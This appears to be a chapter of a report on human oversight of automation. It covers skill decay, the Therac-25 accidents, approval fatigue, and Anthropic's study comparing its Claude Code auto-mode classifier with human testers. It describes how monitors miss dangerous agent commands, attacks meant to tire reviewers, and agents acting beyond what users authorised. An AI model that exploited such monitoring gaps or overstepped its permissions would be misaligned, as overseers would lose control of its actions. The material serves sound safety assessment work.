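Loss of ability over longer periods is a better-established problem. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews research finding that unused skills decay, and that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position. In a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on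 a manual approach more strongly than total flight experience did.

Gan and Gan model why organisations let skills decline even when they can foresee the problem. In the model, people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the organisation decides how much practice to pay for. While the checker works, a better one leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch, so practice has less benefit. An organisation that minimises its expected costs therefore cuts practice when it improves the checker. In the model's numerical example, the organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

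These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on any real organisation. The direction of the effect also depends on what people need their skill for. If they need it only when the checker is down, a more accurate checker is not by itself a reason to cut practice. Still, Bainbridge's final irony becomes a budgeting problem in the model, in which practice looks least worthwhile when a failure would do the most harm.

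Retraining after a failure comes too late for decisions made before it takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their ability each month without practice, and new training takes effect only in the fourth month after a failure. To still have enough ability in the third month, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times what the task requires. If an organisation keeps its staff at exactly the required level and plans to retrain them if the checker fails, their ability will be too low for most of the wait.

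Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. Under US rules that Gan and Gan cite, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also practise specified abnormal events and take an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.

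Recommending practice is weaker than requiring it, because there may be no check that operators do it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots maintained their manual skills and was poorly equipped to find out how often they flew by hand.

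Operators can practice outside live work. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice can teach specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Radiologists could read a set of old scans each month without the tool and then see which bleeds they had missed. An engineer who supervises a coding agent could diagnose and repair a deliberately broken copy of the system by hand. Such exercises take working time, but they give quick and certain feedback on errors, which routine work often lacks.

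### Which errors, and for how long

Training does reduce some errors, but each method has evidence for only part of the problem, and mostly over short periods.

| Training | What improved | What did not | Time over which researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about limits | Not measured against an uninformed group in these studies | Some doctors still followed planted errors; 28% of drivers crashed | 30 minutes of driving for the drivers |
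| Explanation of bias | Commission errors, by about a third | Omission errors | The same session |
| Planted misses | Omission errors at the first real miss, from 80% to 18% | Commission errors | The same day |
| Planted wrong diagnoses | Checking of the aid's diagnoses | Checking while the aid was silent | The same experiment |
| Recurrent unaided practice | Associated with better manual flying | Did not prevent lower detection on days without AI in Poland | Months, in observational studies |

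Training also succeeded in the laboratory under favourable conditions. Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were always right, and the Berlin students could call up the evidence with a click. A doctor weighing a chatbot's diagnosis has no reference that is always right, and an engineer may need an hour to verify a change that an AI agent made in seconds. These operators could remember all their training and still lack the time or evidence to use it.

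Planted misses are the most promising addition to the hospital's course because the hospital's main concern is omission errors. The sessions should also include false flags and feedback on each scan. None of the training experiments followed people for even a month, so how often to repeat the sessions is a guess. The hospital could start with a short session every quarter, as reactor operators' practice is counted quarterly, and use the scores at the start of each session to see how much of the benefit its radiologists have lost since the last one. If they have lost most of it, the hospital needs to shorten the interval or stop relying on the course to prevent missed bleeds.

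## Technical safeguards that prevent, catch or limit mistakes

If the hospital can't rely on a course to prevent missed bleeds, it needs protection that doesn't depend on what its radiologists remember. Technical safeguards fall into three classes, according to when they act:

- Prevention acts before the mistake, by making it impossible or harder to make. Narrow permissions limit what an AI agent can touch, and interlocks keep a machine from running in a dangerous state.
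- Detection acts between the mistake and the harm. A second person may have to approve an action, a camera may monitor a driver's attention, or software may review each command before it runs.
- Limitation acts once the mistake has taken effect, by keeping the damage small or reversible. Examples are an undo function, the release of a change to a few customers first, and rollback to an earlier version.

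Oil and gas companies draw safeguards on a "bow-tie" diagram, with the accident in the middle, the barriers that could stop it on the left and those that limit its consequences on the right. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, describe the version used at Equinor, a Norwegian energy company. An operator's task can also be a barrier, but technical barriers should, as far as practicable, keep working when other barriers fail. Ringstad and colleagues criticise current approaches to AI risk for relying too heavily on people as the last barrier.

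Safeguards can easily lose their independence from one another. Suppose a company protects its customer database with a permission limit and a nightly backup. If an engineer forgets to remove a coding agent's administrator rights, and those rights also cover the backups, that one mistake defeats both safeguards.

### Permissions and sandboxes

A permission limit works through a check outside the AI model. If an agent without permission to delete a table tries to do so, the database checks the agent's account and rejects the command. A written instruction such as "never touch the live database" is weaker, because the model has to interpret and follow it.

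Many teams write security rules of this kind in a file of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such rules with the agent's built-in controls. An automated classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human checks suggested that this estimate was too high. A permission rule can block a named command or folder, but it can't inspect content, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets". An assessor should find out which rules in a safety case are enforced by software and which are only requests to the model.

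A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can act freely without reaching anything outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox protects only if it is configured correctly, so operators can still make mistakes. But they have one configuration to get right, which a colleague can check without time pressure, instead of hundreds of quick decisions.

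Some harm comes from combining actions that are each acceptable. An agent may need permission to read customer records and to send email, but together these permissions let it email the records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. This is a problem for both permission rules and a person who sees only the latest command.

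### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) removed interlocks from the design of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, and relied on software and an operator's keystroke instead. The machine then gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal, which Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

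The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a filter in its path absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main hazard was a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position. On the older Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors, yet assigned the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion without justification.

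In March 1986, an experienced operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She noticed the slip, corrected it and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The screen showed her settings as "verified", but she had made the correction so quickly that the software missed it. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" for "proceed", as operators normally did after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when a typical treatment is about 200. The patient died five months after the accident. Within three weeks of it, the same correction on the same machine had led to a second patient's fatal overdose.

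Requiring operators to press "P" after a pause was a poor safeguard, partly because pauses were frequent and nearly always harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The display also showed too low a dose, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so even a very alert operator would have thought the patient needed more. Leveson and Turner conclude that a manufacturer can't assign this kind of check to operators without giving them some means of detecting errors.

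Experienced operators were more likely to trigger the accident because the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings quickly. The clinic's physicist had to rehearse before he could reproduce it at will.

The Therac-20 contained the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, new students' unusual ways of editing triggered the fault, tripping the machine's fuses and breakers as often as three times a week. The independent circuits kept the beam off, so Leveson and Turner call the fault "just a nuisance" there. The two machines differed in other ways too, but accident research rarely offers a comparison this close to a controlled one.

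AECL was slow to remove the "P" keystroke, which let operators continue treatment after a malfunction. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked the company to make dose malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. Its final plan, in July 1987, ended the retries and used all three classes of safeguard. The plan kept the beam from starting with the turntable out of position, added a separate sensor to show operators where the turntable was, and added a hardware circuit to shut the beam off after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the cause.

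Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. About 30 years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A company whose only protection against deleting a database is an "approve" button has repeated the Therac-25's design, because the software proposes an action and a person who sees many harmless pauses presses a key.

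### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in people's attention to approval requests that are frequent and nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes it in users of Claude Code, which by default used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests at the time, and 97% according to Anthropic's figures in August 2026.

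If 97% of permission requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer accepts 97% of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. What users do to avoid the requests is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but accepting it authorises whatever code the script contains.

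More requests can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions to review with one that sends hundreds. The stricter guard may be less safe, though most people would think otherwise, because its dangerous request may arrive after 300 harmless ones, when the reviewer has got used to clicking "approve". Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

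Users pay more attention to some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they are inconvenient rather than dangerous, but they do seem to read them. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service has an option to return control to the operator, who can change the details of an action or add context before it goes ahead, which takes more thought than clicking to approve it.

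Attention monitoring is meant to detect inattention. In a car, a camera can follow the driver's gaze and trigger a warning if it leaves the road for too long. A company could similarly record how long its engineers take to approve each command, since one second is too short to read 200 lines. This safeguard measures whether people are looking but can miss a failure to understand what they see, as the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment had their eyes on the object.

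### Automated review and 1,053 testers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect. Claude Code's "auto mode" is a form of automated review in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. All other actions go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower step then uses reasoning to review whatever the filter stopped. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision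 returns to a person.

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic compared this classifier with people. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

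| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The gain is small partly because testers stopped 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had missed commands independently of each other, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

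Approval fatigue explains only some of the missed commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been approving requests quickly from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, fresh testers still missed about 83%. Fewer requests would help, but something other than fatigue caused the early misses.

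We have good reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies to working engineers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no project of their own to lose and little sense of which commands were normal. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but about the wrong thing. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it to justify changing that product's default setting. Still, an engineer would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier.

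The 89% figure may also overstate the classifier's performance, because the commands were clearly dangerous and real cases are often ambiguous. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave the classifier 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

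On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower step reduced the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on the 52 overreaching actions it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. A company more concerned about damage to its database than delays to its engineers might prefer the fast filter alone.

Other evidence tentatively favours the classifier. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, adversarially tested the classifier with synthetic cases and recommended changes. The classifier's miss rate on those cases then fell from 12% to 7%.

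Claude Code now starts in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The study in which people stopped so little didn't test review by an engineer who knows the system and has three changes to examine in a week. That engineer is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth request, so the study's numbers aren't evidence for or against careful review in a safety case. However effective the engineer's review is, using it with the classifier gives more protection than using it alone.

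The agent in the earlier example issues 10,000 commands a month, 10 of them destructive. At the error rates Anthropic reports, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 harmless commands a month, a number engineers can probably tolerate. It would also let one or two destructive commands through.

### Cues about accuracy

Some safeguards leave the decision to the operator but indicate what needs closer checking. In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested one such safeguard in a randomised trial with much the same format as their earlier one. This time, all 72 AI-trained physicians could consult six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the chatbot's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal for each case.

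Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings set the light. Under the registered design, the light was red if their average confidence was below the chatbot's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Physicians who had these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect on students, perhaps because it appeared on every instruction and so didn't indicate which one to check. The traffic light varies from case to case, but the trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The interval also includes effects too small to matter much. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, which may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong diagnosis. Planted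 errors may also be easier for the raters to detect than natural ones.

A safeguard that works in a short session may not keep working in a clinic. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts and reordered menus in electronic health records meant to improve the treatment of older people with diabetes. A pilot at two clinics raised adherence to a guideline by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

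*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Software can also make operators commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Committing first therefore doesn't stop people from giving up correct answers, but it does leave a record of each change, so software could send changed answers for review by a colleague who has seen neither version.

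### Undo, staged release and rollback

People and classifiers both miss some mistakes, so the company also has to limit the damage those mistakes can do. Undo functions keep the old state for a while. A version-control system stores every earlier version of the code, and a database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. Rollback restores a whole system to an earlier version. In a staged release, the company gives a change to a small share of customers first and waits before releasing it to more.

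Most of these measures depend on someone noticing the mistake in time. Suppose the agent makes a change with a billing error that would affect all 200,000 of a company's customers. If the change goes to 1% of them first, and monitoring is certain to reveal the error at that stage, it affects only 2,000. But if monitoring reveals such errors only 80% of the time, the expected number is 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 200,000, or 41,600. Better monitoring would reduce that number far more than a smaller first stage would. Similarly, backups kept for 30 days can't undo a fault that nobody notices for 40 days.

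Other harm can't be undone, such as a radiation dose or a password posted on a public website. The less reversible a mistake is, the more the assessor should expect safeguards that prevent it. Anthropic roughly follows this logic in its auto mode classifier, which concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives information about what would be lost.

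The hospital can limit harm mostly by catching mistakes quickly. A missed bleed does more damage the longer it goes untreated, so a second reading within hours could prevent harm that a monthly audit can't. The hospital can also stage updates to the tool by running a new version in the background for a few weeks while the old one continues to order the list. Staff could examine the scans on which the two versions disagree.

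### Do safeguards breed reliance on themselves?

People can become complacent about a safeguard, just as they can about the system it guards. In September 1985, AECL modified the Therac-25 at a clinic in Yakima, Washington, and claimed that this improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient developed striped burns that winter, the staff considered an overdose but rejected the idea, partly because of the new safety devices. They even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. A second patient at the clinic received an overdose about a year later.

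A good safeguard is supposed to let people attend to other things, so relying on it isn't wrong in itself. The assessor's concern is whether people rely on it more than its performance justifies, or take more risks because of it. Anthropic says that auto mode lets its agent work unattended for longer, and that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. In the study, the testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11.0%, so the number of dangerous commands would have to grow nearly eightfold before as many got through. But an engineer who used to catch 90% by careful reading, and now reads nothing, is no safer with the classifier, because the share that gets through rises from 10% to 11.0%.

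Reliance can also change what operators do without making them passive. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems. That may be a better use of their attention, if they can still tell when something is going wrong.

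A safeguard that works can hide the fault it protects against. The Chicago centre's Therac-20 had been blowing fuses ever since it arrived, but the centre's physicist traced the problem to the software only after hearing about the deaths in Texas. Each blown fuse was a sign of a fault in code that the Therac-25 ran without the same protection. A company with a coding agent should therefore record every command its safeguards block and find out why the agent issued it, especially before an engineer proposes removing a safeguard because nothing has ever gone wrong.

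## How to test whether mistakes are caught

A log of blocked commands shows what a company's safeguards caught, but not what they missed. To count the missed mistakes, a tester has to know where all the mistakes are, and the surest way to know that is to introduce them deliberately.

### What counts as a catch

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the overseer has to notice a fault, understand that it calls for action, and be able to act in time. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

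A test should follow each planted mistake through to its outcome. The drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment would have passed a test that checked only where they were looking. The tester should also record how long it took to catch the mistake, because a radiologist who spots a bleed an hour after opening the scan has caught it, but the patient may already be worse off.

Overseers can also cause harm. If a radiologist reports a bleed that isn't there, a stroke patient may not get a clot-dissolving drug. The tester has to subtract this harm from the harm that oversight prevents. To do this, the tester needs to find out what would have happened without the overseer, for example by running the tool alone on the same scans.

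Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results over weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The two need separate tests. To test systemic oversight, the hospital could give its safety officer a month of figures in which the bleed tool's detection rate falls, without pointing out the fall, and measure how long the officer takes to object.

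### Building the test

If the hospital wants to test its radiologists with the bleed tool, the participants should include new doctors and night staff, not only the enthusiasts who chose the product. They should have taken the same course as everyone else, and some time should have passed since.

The workload in the test also has to be realistic. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was meant to collect ideas for better interfaces and did not report how many errors participants caught. Still, a test that gave the same people only five answers in 20 minutes would show little about how they would cope with 82.

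The planted system faults should cover each important type of error, as in a practice set for training. Real failures of the tool are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Participants should not know how many faults to expect.

Testers can also plant operator slips to see whether the system catches them, since natural slips are too rare to wait for. For example, a radiographer who knows about the test sends the wrong set of images, or a technician leaves the AI tool disconnected after maintenance. A planted slip shows whether a safeguard works, but not how often staff make that slip. The hospital can learn that only by watching ordinary work.

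Finally, the tester needs to record false alarms as well as hits and misses, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every fault. For example, if an engineer reviews 200 commands from a coding agent, 20 of them destructive, and rejects them all, the engineer catches all 20 but also blocks 180 non-destructive commands.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits: destructive commands blocked, of 20 | 18 | 18 |
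| Misses: destructive commands approved, of 20 | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms: harmless commands blocked, of 180 | 9 | 90 |

Both engineers have a hit rate of 90%, but A is much better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For A, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. For B, it is 1.28 − 0, or about 1.3. B reaches the same hit rate only by being more suspicious. If the agent issues 10,000 commands a month, B would block about 5,000 harmless ones, and the company would soon tell B to block fewer.

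### How medical-device makers do it

Makers of medical devices already end development with a usability test, which the standard IEC 62366-1 calls a "summative evaluation". Medical Device HQ's *How to perform the summative evaluation for medical devices (IEC 62366-1)* explains that its purpose is to obtain objective evidence that people can use the interface safely.

The US regulator's name for this is human factors validation testing. FDA set out how to do it in 2016. It revised the guidance in August 2026, but according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), its core expectations for validation did not change. The test runs roughly as follows:

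1. The manufacturer lists the critical tasks, meaning those in which an error could cause serious harm, and defines success for each one in advance.
2. It recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. The manufacturer's own employees can't normally take part.
3. It gives participants the training that real users will get. If most users will get none, participants get none.
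4. It waits, because people forget. A break of an hour is sometimes enough, but a gap of one or more days is appropriate in other cases, particularly if forgetting is itself a source of risk.
5. Participants use the final design in realistic conditions, which may include dim light, distractions and several alarms at once. They work without help and don't describe their thoughts aloud, since nobody does that on a ward. They can consult the manual, but nobody tells them to.
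6. Observers record errors, confusion and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers. They then interview each participant.

For the bleed tool, radiologists and radiographers do different tasks, so the supplier would need at least 30 people.

FDA sets no pass mark. The manufacturer has to find the cause of each serious error and remove it if a design change can do so. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. The manufacturer learns from interviews that the screen confused all three, as well as two others who made no error and would have been missed by a count of errors. It then redesigns the screen and tests it again.

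If serious errors remain, the manufacturer must show that it can't practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. If it proposes "additional training", it needs data showing that the training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is a good rule for AI-enabled systems generally, because it treats training as a safeguard that must itself be tested.

The method has two gaps for an assessor concerned with oversight. A test given after an hour's break shows little about what operators will remember in six months, so the hospital should repeat it later. The test also covers oversight failures only if someone includes them in the list of tasks. FDA asks manufacturers to consider rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm, which should include a bleed the tool has missed. But a supplier that lists only "open the scan" and "read the flag"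 could pass without showing any participant a missed bleed.

Deliberate shortcuts can also go untested. IEC (2020) states that the standard's process can identify risks from abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. If the night staff habitually leave unflagged scans until morning and the manufacturer classes this as abnormal use, the summative evaluation need not cover it.

### What 15 people can and can't show

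The minimum of 15 people comes from research on finding design flaws. FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst sample found 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but the worst found only 55%. Going from 15 to 30 added only two percentage points to the average.

A test can reveal a flaw when only one or two participants run into it, but measuring how often people fail takes far more participants. The FDA describes validation as mainly qualitative and says its purpose is not to measure how often errors occur. Citing "15 out of 15 participants succeeded" in a safety case as evidence of a low error rate is therefore a misuse of the test.

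Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Fifteen successes can't rule out a miss rate of 18%, though the true rate may well be far lower. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a miss, or 473 trials with only one.

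Trials by the same person are not independent, so giving 15 people 20 planted faults each does not amount to 300 independent trials. If one radiologist in 15 never looks properly at unflagged scans, a random group of 15 has a 36% chance of containing nobody like that ((14/15)¹⁵). The group could then pass all 300 trials, although the true miss rate among radiologists was at least 6.7%. A better estimate for radiologists in general requires testing more people, because extra trials per person only improve the estimate for the 15 tested.

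### Crash-test methods for inattentive drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, rates the safeguards in cars with partial automation. These cars can steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes the test procedure, which includes deliberate misuse. A test driver acts out lapses of attention, and cameras record how the car responds.

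In some tests, for example, the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel or holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. In others, the driver tries to defeat the monitoring by covering the driver-facing camera with foil, hiding their face under a cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap, or strapping an ankle weight to the wheel to imitate a hand. The driver performs almost every test three times, and the worst result counts.

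IIHS gives demerits in seven categories. A total of up to 9 earns a "good" rating, 10 to 29 "acceptable", 30 to 49 "marginal" and anything higher "poor". The last column of the table counts the "good" ratings listed in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| Category | Main requirements for "good" | Demerits for "poor" | Systems rated "good", of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects where the eyes and head point and whether the hands are free | 30 | 0 |
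| Attention reminders | Two types of alert within 10 seconds; a third type, or an emergency slowdown, within 20 | 30 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help, and locks the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive | 30 | 1 |
| Lane changes | Driver starts or confirms each one | 5 | 12 |
| Restarting after a stop | No automatic restart after two minutes, or while the driver looks away | 5 | 7 |
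| Shared steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | 10 | 11 |
| Safety features | Works only with seat belt, emergency braking and lane-departure features on | 50 | 3 |

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that of the 14 systems, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The best was Lexus's Teammate, with 21 demerits. When its driver looked away and held the block, it began visual and audible alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Two Genesis systems and a second Lexus system took no emergency action, even when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

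The weights strongly affect these results. A "poor" for safety features adds 50 demerits, enough to make the overall rating poor, and eight systems received one. Ford's two systems came closest to meeting the driver-monitoring requirements and had only 23 and 20 demerits from the other six categories, so they would have been rated acceptable without the "poor" for safety features. An assessor who wants to know how well a car detects inattention should therefore look at the category scores rather than the overall rating.

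IIHS expected rapid improvement, partly because software updates could fix some of the faults. The ratings can't yet show whether the systems improved, because in early 2026 IIHS still listed only the original 14, from model years 2021 to 2024. The two Tesla systems had run software from before a December 2023 recall.

Three trials would be very few for testing a person. A system that failed to raise an alert 10% of the time would still have a 73% chance of passing all three (0.9³). Software tends to respond more consistently than people when conditions stay the same, so we can learn more from three trials of a car than from three trials of a driver. But IIHS tests in daylight and fair weather on straight roads, and forbids sunglasses in tests that track the eyes, so a camera that works every time in those conditions could still fail at dusk.

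Because the tests use an actor who looks down on cue, they also can't show how often real drivers look away, or whether an alert makes them understand a danger. To meet Gaube and colleagues' definition, safeguards would have to reduce crashes or injuries, and the ratings don't measure either. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. Its president, David Harkey, was slightly more positive in WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), saying that such systems can improve safety but may also enable distraction.

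Other industries could still copy the method. A company could script ten slips by an engineer who supervises a coding agent, such as connecting it to the live database or leaving administrator rights in place. It could add a few deliberate workarounds, then measure how long each safeguard takes to respond.

### Why frequent faults flatter the operator

A test of operators has to contain many faults to produce enough trials in an afternoon, but people search differently when targets are common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, volunteers gave up sooner, often before they had searched for as long as it usually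 took to find one.

Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger. A volunteer who has pressed "nothing there" 50 times in a row can press it again before realising that a tool is in view. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct their answers. An undo button is therefore worth having, but it won't solve the problem for a radiologist looking for a faint bleed.

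The effect also occurs among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12%. These six knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, the session greatly underestimated how often radiologists missed cancers in normal screening.

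Each year, the bleed tool fails to flag 50 scans that contain a bleed. If radiologists missed bleeds at the rates found in the mammogram study, they would miss 15 of the 50 in practice, but a test in which half the scans showed a bleed would predict only 6. The trials in which half of a chatbot's recommendations to physicians contained errors may likewise underestimate how often physicians miss errors in practice. The study of coding approvals was more realistic in this respect because each tester saw only one planted command.

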